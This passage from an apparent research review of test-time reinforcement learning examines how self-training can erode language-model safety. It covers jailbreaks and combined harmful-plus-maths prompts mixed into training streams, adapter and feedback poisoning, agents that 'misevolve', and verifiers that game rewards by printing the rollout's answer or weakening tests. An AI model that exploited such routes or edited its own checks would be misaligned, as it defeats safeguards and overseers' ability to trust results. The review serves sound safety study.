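The same applies to honesty. Suppose five of eight rollouts guess the same number and three reply that the question doesn't give enough information to answer it. TTRL then reinforces the guess and penalises the honest replies, even if they are right. But most of the experimental evidence concerns refusals.

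Refusals may be easy to disturb because they depend heavily on how a response begins. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models until they stopped refusing and found that the outputs had changed most in the first few tokens. An update that shifts only the probabilities of those tokens can turn a refusal into an answer without teaching the model anything harmful.

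### Harmful prompts among mathematics questions

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested TTRL on five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on AMC questions for 250 steps, with 64 votes per question and no KL penalty. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that produced a harmful response.

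Training on mathematics alone hardly affected safety. Across the five models and three collections of jailbreaks, 14 of the 15 jailbreak success rates changed by six percentage points or less. The other improved, falling from 35% to 5%.

Khattar and colleagues then mixed about 50 jailbreaks into the AMC questions and trained the models for 350 steps, so that the amount of mathematics in training stayed the same as before. The table gives attack success rates (%) before and after training, measured on other jailbreaks from the same collection.

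| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Thirteen of the 15 rates fell and one rose. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour dominates at the start, safe or unsafe. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit that conclusion, because it gave harmful responses to 74% of the Llama Artifacts prompts before training and to none afterwards.

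Safety probably improved here partly because of how the program extracts answers for voting. When a response contains no boxed number, the program takes its last token as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 40 of 64 rollouts comply, each with a different ending, and 24 refuse with the same ending, refusal wins by 24 votes to 1. Grouping responses by meaning could reverse the result.

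Some of the improvement may also come from a loss of ability, since a model that gives fewer useful answers of any kind also gives fewer harmful ones. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-1B often replied to mathematics questions that this was a classic problem and the answer was 0. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the same model's starting rate on WildJailbreak was 20% in the mathematics-only experiment and 6% in this one.

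The jailbreaks reduced TTRL's gains in mathematics in all 15 cases, by 1.5 to 14 points. Llama-3.2-3B normally rose from 22.0% to 31.5% on AMC, but with jailbreaks in the stream it finished below where it started, at between 18.1% and 21.7%. Llama-3-8B fell to zero with the Llama Artifacts prompts. An attacker could therefore use jailbreak prompts to damage a service even if the model refused every harmful request.

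### Harmless prompts and combined prompts

Harmless prompts weakened refusals more than most of the jailbreaks did. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts instead, the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k rose by 2 to 16 percentage points across all five models. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest rise, from 4% to 20%. They suggest that the reward made the models more willing to follow instructions in general. Another possible explanation is that the rewards were close to arbitrary, since open-ended responses have no natural majority answer. In either case, an ordinary mixture of user requests may be riskier than a stream of mathematics problems.

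The most damaging prompts combined a harmful request with a mathematics question. The vote is on the mathematical answer, but the update strengthens the whole response, including any harmful part. The success rate of held-out jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B rose from about 1% to 45%, and the model's AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. With a different set of harmful requests, the same model became less safe until about step 100 but then returned to its starting level of safety.

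Khattar and colleagues also tried a simple filter that gives no reward unless the majority answer is a number. It worked against plain jailbreaks in a test on the smallest Qwen model, but not against the combined prompts, which also end in a number.

### Training without a vote

Other kinds of test-time update can also weaken refusals. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) briefly trained models to predict the text of a user's request, had them answer it, and then reset the weights. They used 50 plainly worded harmful requests and counted a request as a failure if any of ten responses to it was harmful. With LoRA, the average failure rate rose from 4% to 17%. More training did not always make this worse, as Qwen3-8B went from 0% to 16% after one step but was at 2% after five. When an attacker could also supply a few training examples,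 the average reached 95%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that self-distillation can make a model comply with more unsafe requests. They gave a model 20 harmful requests, none of which it initially answered in a harmful way, and added a harmless cue such as "Excellent". They then trained the model to give the same responses without the cue, and repeated the process with the updated model. Qwen3-14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, rose from 31% to 97%.

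The model became unsafe even though it had learned from its own safe responses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes how responses begin, and that each round adds to the change. A cue telling the model not to help had no such effect. Their figures come from the checkpoint with the highest harmfulness scores on validation questions, so they describe roughly the worst point of each run. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who tracked only those would not have noticed that the model had become unsafe.

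Harmless requests caused the decline when they were selected for their effect on the weights, but not when they were chosen at random. SOLO, the screen-agent method, also trains a model on its own predictions, but it doesn't add a cue, so the result may not apply to it.

### Self-improving agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They separately tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

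| What changed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on coding tasks it set itself | Safe responses fell to 59.5% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals of such requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Tools | Eight large models | The agents made or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average |

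The rows use different tests, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared, but the memory and workflow results show that freezing the weights does not keep an agent safe. The coding agent had only added strategies from past tasks to its prompt. Telling it to treat these as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%. For the agent with changed weights, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses to only 62.75%, below its original level.

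Weight changes also made one computer-use agent less cautious. After training on tasks of increasing difficulty, it began carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

According to *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving agents, such before-and-after comparisons do not show whether self-improvement caused a particular failure. Shao and colleagues partly answer this objection for weight updates. They measured the safety of two 7B models every ten steps during 200 steps of training, and it declined fairly steadily. But at least one run started from a base model, which has had little training in refusing requests, so the result is weaker evidence about a finished assistant.

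Storing experience in memory can make an agent only slightly less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent's attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% after it stored experience from more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks.

### Whom a hostile input can reach

How far a hostile input can spread depends on what the system keeps afterwards.

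| What the system keeps | Whom the input can affect | What removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The current session | Ending the session |
| Written notes | Anyone whose session loads them | Deleting the notes |
| An adapter for one session | Later answers in that session | Discarding the adapter |
| An adapter for one user | That user's later sessions | Resetting the adapter |
| Updated weights shared by all | Every later user | Restoring earlier weights |

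Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied adapters that last for one session. They wrote 100 conversations that became gradually more harmful over 12 turns, and ran each one twice, once with frozen weights and once with an update after every turn except the last. At least one of Llama-3.1-8B's ten final responses was harmful in 20% of conversations with frozen weights and in 51% with updates. Across four models, updates raised this share by an average of 22 percentage points.

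The increase came largely from the content of the updates. It mostly disappeared when Feng and colleagues kept the conversation the same but trained the adapter on harmless or unrelated text. They also sent Qwen3-8B only the final request, without the earlier conversation. With the trained adapter, 35% of requests produced at least one harmful response in ten attempts, compared with 5% without it.

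The damage was mostly confined to the request that the conversation had led up to. With one attempt, the adapter raised the success rate on that request from 1% to 8%, but only to 2.1% on requests from other conversations. If a provider accidentally kept one such adapter, the next user would probably face little extra risk. The experiment does not cover merging updates from thousands of sessions.

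A model that screened users' messages flagged all 100 conversations before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh turns. A monitor that looked for suspicious changes in the adapter missed all 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. Checking the text before training therefore worked much better than checking the weights afterwards, at least for openly harmful text.

False information is harder to screen. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) examined systems that learn from users' ratings, where one user can draw out a false statement and rate it highly. To test how much this could change a model, they first put the false examples directly into the training data, as 10% of 2,000 examples. A 7B model then chose the false statement on 97% of multiple-choice questions about it, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They report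 that the attack also works for a user who can only write prompts and rate responses, and that it can spread insecure code and false financial news.

TTRL has no ratings for users to abuse, but they still choose the prompts, and a prompt can largely determine the majority answer. If that answer is false and the provider trains shared weights on the prompt, people who never saw the prompt may get the same false answer.

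An attacker who is not a user could design a web page to look like a completed task, which could mislead SOLO's judge and get a bad episode into the training data. Each episode contributes to at most four updates, but their effect remains in the adapter. Wang and colleagues did not test hostile pages, and they consider such a test necessary before anyone uses the method outside a sandbox.

When later updates build on a bad one, restoring the weights from before the bad update also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found little research on repairing versions built on a bad update, or on whether an agent stays safe once it resumes learning.

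### When training leaves safety intact

The best counter-evidence comes from reinforcement learning with true answers. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) trained and tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. On five sets of unsafe prompts, the trained models stayed about as safe as before or became safer.

They also explain when this should happen. Let $g$ be the probability that a kind of response earns the reward and $s$ the probability that it is safe. As in the earlier calculation for majority votes, the ideal update under a KL penalty multiplies each probability by a factor, here $w = e^{g/\beta}$. The change in safety is then at most

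$$\frac{|\text{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the average refer to the original model. If reward and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Suppose instead that half of the responses earn the reward and 80% of those are safe, while all the others are safe. With $\beta = 1$, the update raises the rewarded share from 50% to 73%, and overall safety falls from 90% to about 85%.

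Independence is plausible for a checked mathematics answer but fails when a model votes on a harmful request, because the vote is itself a choice between refusing and complying. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training on one prompt affects responses to another. The mathematics-only runs by Khattar and colleagues suggest that this effect can be small even with voted rewards.

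Self-training can also target safety directly. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) have a model judge its own responses against criteria based on a written specification of good behaviour. They report safety improvements that extend to unfamiliar situations. Unlike a majority vote, the specification provides a standard that doesn't depend on the model's most common responses.

### From small models to frontier systems

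Model size does not have a consistent effect. When Antonelli and colleagues trained on the user's request alone, Qwen3-32B never exceeded a failure rate of 2%, and Llama-3-70B rose from 4% to at most 8%, or two more requests out of 50. But they had not tuned the settings for these larger models. With hostile training examples, the same two models reached 78% and 94%, and a 120-billion-parameter model trained through a commercial service reached 100%.

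Larger models did worse in the self-distillation experiments. Compliance fell slightly for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B) but rose by 64 points for the 32B model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to cues in the prompt.

None of these studies updated the weights of a leading closed model. Shao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other top models of 2025, but changed only their memory or tools. The largest model in the TTRL results has 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current frontier system would behave.

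The mechanism should carry over more reliably, since it needs only a reward that counts refusal as a possible answer. A frontier model that refuses nearly every openly harmful request would mostly reinforce its refusals. The risk is greater for requests it sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, where a vote could reinforce either behaviour, and for harmful requests attached to ordinary work.

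## Gates that use only the model's own outputs

The gates that need the fewest resources use no labels, tools or second model. They use information the model already produces while sampling answers, such as how the votes divide, how often the leading answer changes and how probable each token was. Some skip doubtful questions or give them less weight. Others change how the model samples or how the program counts the votes, and a few have the model check its own answers. These gates can help when votes are scattered or unstable, but one that relies on agreement cannot detect a false answer that the model gives nearly every time.

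### Skipping doubtful votes

A majority vote has a winner even when the leading answer has only three votes out of eight. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, propose a method called SCRL that withholds the reward from such weak winners. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label only if

$$p_1 \ge 0.375 \quad \text{and} \quad p_1 - p_2 > 0.125$$

where $p_1$ is its share of the votes and $p_2$ is the runner-up's share. SCRL also penalises answers that are probably wrong. An answer gets a negative label if its share is below 0.125 and its rollouts have at least the average token entropy for that question. The entropy condition protects rare correct answers, which the model tends to write with more certainty. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B's correct rollouts on AIME 2024 had an average entropy of 0.208, compared with 0.288 for its wrong ones. On MATH-500 the gap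 was much smaller, 0.245 against 0.272.

In the group of eight rollouts where A has five votes, B two and C one, A has 62.5% of the votes and leads by 37.5 points, so it passes the gate. No answer gets a negative label, because even a single vote is 12.5% of the total, which is too large a share. SCRL sets the reward for A to its share of the vote, 0.625, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that factor. Apart from a small entropy penalty, the advantages are therefore the same +0.77 and −1.29 as in TTRL. The gate makes a difference when the vote is closer. If the leader has three votes, the runner-up two and three other answers one each, the lead is exactly 12.5 points and no answer gets a positive label.

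Suppose seven of the eight rollouts agree on a false answer and the eighth is correct. That answer has 87.5% of the votes and leads by 75 points, so it passes easily. Each wrong rollout gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65, as in TTRL.

Even when SCRL withholds the positive label, it usually still updates the model. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so penalizing rare answers with negative labels raises the probability of all the others, including the most common answer when it is wrong. In an ablation, SCRL's gain over plain TTRL depended on these negative labels. Without them, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2% on AIME 2025 and 37.7% on AMC, slightly below plain TTRL's 2.6% and 39.4%. With them, it scored 8.4% and 41.5%.

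With 32 votes per question, SCRL raised the average over five tests from TTRL's 33.1% to 34.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 41.6% to 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the 7B model's gain came from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. TTRL peaked at 14.5% there and then degraded, while SCRL reached 41.6%. The 7B model's average gain on the other four tests was 2.8 points. The 3B model did worse on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think equivalent answers written in different ways split the vote, so the gate withheld too many correct labels.

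SCRL also preserved more variety than TTRL. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 67.5% of AMC problems in at least one of 16 attempts. After training on AIME 2025, it solved 54.2% with TTRL and 60.2% with SCRL, so the gate reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

### Following a vote over time

SCRL considers each vote on its own. TTRL-Guard also uses the recent history of each question, because Lin and colleagues found that correct answers often win early votes and then disappear. It records the leading answer's share and the flip rate, which for a single question is the fraction of the last five steps in which the winner changed. It then applies three rules:

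1. It multiplies the question's contribution to the update by 1 minus half the flip rate. If the flip rate is above 0.3 and the leader has more than 60% of the votes, it multiplies the contribution by a further 0.7.
2. While the flip rate is above 0.3, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
3. If the winner used to change often but the leader has averaged more than half the votes over the last five steps, it skips the question with a probability of 70%. It never skips more than a quarter of the questions in one step.

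For example, if the winning answer changed in two of the last five steps and now has 62.5% of the votes, the question gets 56% of its normal weight (0.8 × 0.7).

According to the paper's abstract, the first rule reduces the weight as the flip rate declines, but the formula reduces it most when the flip rate is high, which is when correct answers are still common. In practice, the first rule slows the process by which one answer comes to dominate, while the third rule makes it harder for that answer to become permanent.

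TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. It mostly helped the models keep answering correctly the questions they could already answer. On MATH-500, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost accuracy fell from 15.8% to 5.4%, while the share it newly learned rose only from 0.6% to 1.0%. The share it never mastered rose from 20.2% to 22.0%.

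The extra computation is small. Training steps on MATH-500 took 3.8% longer for the Llama model. They took 29% less time for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the program skipped some updates.

### Giving weak votes less influence

A gate can also keep every question and reduce the influence of weak votes. Wang and colleagues, who separated voting errors into bias and random variation, designed PC-Dr.DPO to limit only the harm from the random variation. It replaces GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of rollouts and makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser. The winner is the rollout that gives the pseudo-label.

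For each pair, a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1 measures how much training has already favoured the winner. It is 0.5 if the weights have not changed since the model produced the rollouts, and it approaches 1 as the two rollouts move apart. The weight of pair $i$ among the pairs for one question is

$$w_i = \frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta_x}}, \qquad \beta_x = \beta_{\text{base}}\,\kappa$$

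where $\kappa$ is the most common answer's share of the votes. This $\beta_x$ is separate from the KL penalty. When the majority is weak, $\beta_x$ is small and most of the weight goes to pairs with a high $\nu$. Those pairs have the least left to learn, since the push from each pair is proportional to $1-\nu$.

Suppose a question has two pairs with $\nu$ equal to 0.8 and 0.4, and $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is 1. The weighted average of $1-\nu$, which limits the size of the update, is 0.25 when three of eight rollouts agree and 0.32 when seven agree. The weaker vote therefore has about a fifth less influence. At the first gradient step on each new batch, however, every $\nu$ is 0.5 and all pairs get equal weight, so the method gives weak votes less influence only if it takes further steps on the same batch.

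PC-Dr.DPO also caches the rollouts on a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote has a different winner, the model trains on the cached rollouts instead. Without the cache, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%. But the cache also stores unanimous wrong answers, and the model then trains on those even when a later majority is correct.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. Two of those 24 are ties in which all the methods collapsed. Its largest gains came where TTRL lowered accuracy. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 53.6% before training, 46.0% after TTRL and 64.7% after PC-Dr.DPO. On MATH-500, the gains over TTRL were only 0.3 to 2.4 points. These comparisons use the last checkpoint of each run, not the best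 one.

DDRL addresses GRPO's failure to discount thin majorities. After 64 votes, it keeps 32 rollouts, at most half of them from the majority answer and the rest from the rarest answers. Majority rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the size of the majority. After training, the model samples 128 new answers per question and is briefly fine-tuned on some of those that agree with the majority.

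The final fine-tuning stage accounts for much of DDRL's best result. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yu and colleagues report an average over three tests of 45.9% with TTRL, 47.0% with the new sampling and advantages, and 52.9% after the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took only three to five minutes, but it is not a gate, because it trains on whichever answer gets the most votes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new sampling and advantages raised the average from 35.3% to 39.7%, and the fine-tuning added only 0.1 points.

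### Changing the samples or the count

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-TTRL*, intervene before the final vote. The program samples half of the planned rollouts and trains on them directly if the leading answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes. If the leader has less, the program prepares one opening of up to 512 tokens, and the model completes the remaining rollouts from there. If the leader has more, the program prepares four shorter openings to encourage variety. It chooses an opening $h$ with a probability of approximately

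$$q_\alpha(h \mid x) \propto \pi(h \mid x)^\alpha$$

with $\alpha = 4$ for a weak vote and $\alpha = 0.25$ for a strong one. If one opening is normally twice as probable as another, the first setting makes it 16 times as probable and the second only 1.2 times.

Hi-TTRL thus treats very strong agreement as a problem, but only because unanimous groups produce no update. If the first eight rollouts all give the same false answer, TTRL leaves the weights unchanged. If Hi-TTRL then adds eight rollouts from varied openings and six of them repeat that answer, the false answer has 14 of 16 votes and training strengthens it. Xu and colleagues found that adding variety to strong votes did not change the winning answer. They count this as a success, but it is one only when that answer is correct.

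Hi-TTRL raised the average over five tests from 42.3% to 49.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 40.6% to 43.3% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 52.9% to 54.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The biggest gain was again on Minerva, where TTRL collapsed with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Changing the sampling temperature instead of the openings took less computation but lowered Qwen3-1.7B-Base's Minerva score from 30.6% to 23.7%. The openings add a fair amount of computation because the program builds them in blocks of 128 tokens and tries ten partial rewrites after each block. A 512-token opening takes roughly 6,900 generated tokens.

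SCOPE keeps the same samples but weights each vote by the model's average confidence over the steps of the solution. *Beyond Majority Voting: Towards Fine-grained and More Reliable Reward Signal* illustrates this with eight responses: three give B, two give D, and one each gives A, C and E. B wins an ordinary vote, but D is correct. D wins the weighted vote if its solutions are on average more than 1.5 times as confident as B's. SCRL would give no positive label here, because B's lead is too small. SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and resamples the weighted votes for each one, so two answers with similar weighted votes can both earn rewards, in different subgroups.

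*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) introduces DARE, a method that gives some reward to every answer that is not extremely rare. The reward grows with the number of votes and shrinks with the entropy of the solutions, and less common answers with low entropy get a bonus. A less common answer can earn more than the most common one only if the model writes the solutions that lead to it with lower entropy.

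Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, also take into account how similar the solutions are. Their program links rollouts that give the same answer, with stronger links between solutions that share more wording and have higher confidence. It then looks for the group with the strongest mutual support. A correct group of $n$ rollouts beats a wrong group of $m$ if

$$c_n > \frac{w_m}{w_n} \cdot \frac{m-1}{n-1}\, c_m$$

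where $c$ is the strength of the links within a group before confidence is included, and $w$ is the group's confidence weight. With 24 wrong rollouts, eight correct ones and equal confidence, the correct group's links must be 3.3 times as strong. If the correct solutions are clearly more confident, the requirement can fall below 1. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that the method can fail when the wrong answers are the more confident ones.

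### Seven votes for a false answer

The table shows what each method does when seven of eight rollouts share a false answer and one is correct.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SCRL | Rewards the false answer |
| TTRL-Guard | If the winner has never changed, applies 85% of the update for up to five steps and then all of it |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Sets $\beta_x$ to 87.5% of its maximum, so the update gets little extra caution |
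| DDRL | Reduces the penalty on the correct rollout from −2.65 to −1, but raises the advantage of each false one it keeps from +0.38 to +1 |
| Hi-TTRL | Adds rollouts from varied openings and rewards the winner of the new vote |
| SCOPE | Rewards the correct answer only if it is more than seven times as confident as the average false one |
| DARE | Rewards the false answer most, unless the correct rollout has much lower entropy |
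| CoRE | Rewards the false answer, because it never selects a lone rollout when others agree |

The rules that use only vote shares could not do better. Entropy and wording could in principle help, but Tan and colleagues found that confidence is a poor guide to errors a model repeats every time. These methods are better suited to cases where the correct answer has nearly as many votes as the leader, or where votes are so scattered that the winner is mostly luck.

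### Comparing the gains

Five of the methods have published results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same three tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent after TTRL and after each method, as measured in each study.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRL | 15.8 → 25.0 | 48.9 → 52.9 | 73.0 → 80.7 |
| SCOPE | 16.5 → 22.5 | 48.9 → 51.2 | 72.6 → 76.9 |
| DARE | 15.8 → 19.8 | 47.3 → 50.2 | 73.0 → 73.6 |
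| Hi-TTRL | 15.9 → 18.3 | 44.9 → 48.1 | 71.4 → 76.9 |
| CoRE | 20.0 → 18.9 | 47.3 → 48.9 | 71.7 → 77.0 |

Plain TTRL's score on AMC varies by 4 points between studies, as much as the largest gain from any of the methods, so differences in sampling and scoring may matter as much as the choice of gate. The gains on MATH-500 are more convincing because it has 500 questions, although DDRL gained only 1.6 points there before the final fine-tuning.

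In the broadest comparison, Mehrish and Vascon tested seven models in 42 combinations of model and test, with three random seeds for each. CoRE improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for TTRL, which suggests a small benefit. CoRE needed no extra rollouts and reached TTRL's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps, so its main advantage may be speed.

A gate that helps one model may not help another. When Lin and colleagues ran SCOPE alongside their own method, SCOPE had the best average for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 29.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it averaged 42.0%, slightly below plain TTRL's 42.3%. Gains also tend to be smaller for stronger models. DDRL improved on TTRL by 7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 1.4 points for the 7B version. With Qwen3-4B reasoning at length, SCRL raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from TTRL's 59.3% to 60.2%, a gain equivalent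 to less than one question.

The thresholds are a more serious problem for deployment, because researchers have checked them against true answers. Yan and colleagues compared settings for SCRL by their accuracy on the same tests they used to report its results. With 64 votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.8% on AIME 2025 with the chosen settings, against 19.0% for TTRL. Of the six other combinations of required lead and entropy penalty they tried, five scored between 18.5% and 19.0%, no better than TTRL. The advantage of the chosen settings is only about one question, so it may be luck. Even if it isn't, it is weak evidence that the same thresholds would help on a new task.

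TTRL-Guard has the same problem. Lin and colleagues used the true answers to MATH-500 to measure the effect of its main settings, and warn that settings tuned on one dataset may harm performance on another. They also expect the method to work best when the model initially solves about 30% to 70% of the tasks, which a developer cannot check without labels.

### Having the model check its answers

A model can also judge a finished answer in a separate step, which adds information if checking is easier than solving. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 94 from 4, 6 and 25 takes some searching, but checking 4 × 25 − 6 takes two simple calculations. He et al. trained a model on Countdown with rewards from its own checks and report preliminary evidence that such rewards may avoid the limits of confidence-based rewards.

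Countdown is unusually favourable because its rules are simple and the proposed answer contains everything the checker needs. The stacked-block problems in the MS-TTRL study are similar. Suppose an answer must pass at least seven of eight checks, as in MS-TTRL, and each check approves a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The correct answer then has an 81% chance of passing and the wrong one about 0.1%, even if the wrong one had seven of the eight original votes.

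Repeated checks cannot correct a bias in the model doing the checking. If the model approves a particular false answer 90% of the time, that answer will pass two independent checks 81% of the time.

A model's check is therefore less likely to catch an error if it depends on the same belief that caused the error. A model that made a slip in a long calculation may well notice it when substituting the result back into the problem. But a model that is wrong about a company's financial year will probably approve a report based on that mistake, and a model that misread the task may misread it again when checking the answer. In the SOLO experiments with web agents, the agent's own model was a less reliable judge than a separate model.

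CoVerRL trains the model to produce and verify answers at the same time, with the aim of improving the checker. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it averaged 27.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3.5 points above plain TTRL), 43.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (1.0 point above) and 58.0% for Qwen3-4B (0.4 points above). These scores don't show how many false majorities the verifier rejected, which would be the best evidence that it overcomes the limit on voting.

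Joint training is also risky because the same weights produce and judge the answers. An update that makes a false answer more common may also make the model more likely to approve it. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the checker would prevent this, but the checker would still have the original model's misconceptions.

A checker's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it catches wrong majority answers. If 96 of 100 majority answers are correct, a checker that approves everything is 96% accurate and catches no errors. A developer would need to collect majority answers known to be wrong and count how many the checker rejects.

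## Gates that use outside evidence

A model's misconceptions don't affect how a Python interpreter runs code, and they usually don't appear in an answer key written by people. Developers can use such outside evidence before an update to correct the reward, or afterwards to decide whether to deploy the new weights. Either check takes more effort than counting votes, and it helps only if the evidence is relevant to the agent's actual tasks.

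### Checking answers with a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* presents T3RL, which changes only the vote in TTRL:

1. A second language model, the verifier, reads the problem and one rollout, and writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. If the result matches the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as several votes, typically five.
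4. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as in TTRL.

Suppose again that seven of eight rollouts share a false answer and one is correct. Even if a perfect verifier gives each correct rollout five votes, the false answer wins by seven votes to five. If six rollouts share the false answer and two are correct, the correct answer wins by ten to six. A weight of ten would let the lone correct rollout win, but it would also increase the effect of each verifier mistake.

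The main verifier, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, made many mistakes. It judged 73.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rollouts correctly, but only a quarter of the rollouts it approved were right, and it missed nearly half of the right ones. These figures imply that it approved just under a quarter of the wrong rollouts, and that only about 13% of all rollouts were right, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been 87% accurate. If an approved rollout counts as five votes and any other as one, a correct rollout gets about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.9. A correct answer can therefore overtake a false one that has up to about 1.6 times as many rollouts.

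T3RL still beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests. The average gain for each model was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest single gain was with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where the score rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, a difference of one and a half questions. DDRL, which uses no tools, reached 25.0% with the same model on the same test, so a weak verifier is not clearly better than a good rule for handling votes.

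The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 80.8% of AIME questions and 35.0% of MATH-500 questions. Verification changed the winning answer on only 5.4% of all AIME questions and 12.9% of all MATH-500 questions, so most wrong majorities remained even if every change was a correction.

The results were much better when the tool suited the task exactly, as it did for logic puzzles in which the player must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. The verifier translated these puzzles into logical constraints for the Z3 solver. TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T3RL raised it to 78.5%. But Z3 can solve these puzzles outright, so the verifier nearly had access to the correct answers.

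Checking 64 rollouts per question took 61% more tokens than plain TTRL. But with 16 rollouts, T3RL reached 20.0% on AIME, above TTRL's score with 64, and used 60% fewer tokens. Running the programs took less than 1% of the training time.

### Programs that confirm a mistake

A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters lowered a small model's average over the three tests to 14.3%, from 15.7% with plain TTRL. On a problem about counting the starting grids that lead to a certain pattern, the verifier repeated the rollout's reasoning in comments and then wrote a single command that printed the rollout's answer, 1. The command ran without error, so its output matched the answer and the answer earned extra votes. Other programs consisted of endless comments and produced no result.

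A capable verifier can also misread the task in the same way as the agent, and its program will then confirm the mistake. A software test that checks only whether a function runs will pass a function that returns the wrong number. An agent that can edit its own tests can earn the reward by weakening them.

Which model uses the tool also matters. When the trained model called the interpreter during its rollouts, and the program took a majority vote on the results, performance fell below that of plain TTRL. The paper attributes this to faulty code and faulty reasoning being mixed in the same vote. For an agent that already works through tools, this is a reason to keep the checking program separate from the actions it checks.

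### Retraining the judge on known answers

Many tasks have no program that can check them. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO*, use a trained judge instead, called a critic, and keep correcting it with a set of problems whose answers they know. They first train both the policy and the critic on about 17,000 labelled mathematics problems, and then alternate between two steps:

1. The policy answers labelled problems, and the critic learns to predict which responses are correct.
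2. The policy answers unlabelled test questions, and the critic's score for each finished response becomes its reward.

The critic also scores the unfinished response after every token. The advantage of token $t$ is the final score minus the score at that point:

$$A_t = V(x, y_{1:T}) - V(x, y_{1:t})$$

If the critic scores a half-finished solution at 0.3 and the complete one at 0.8, the token at the halfway point has an advantage of +0.5. The advantage does not depend on votes, so a correct answer that appears once can get a larger advantage than a wrong one that appears seven times.

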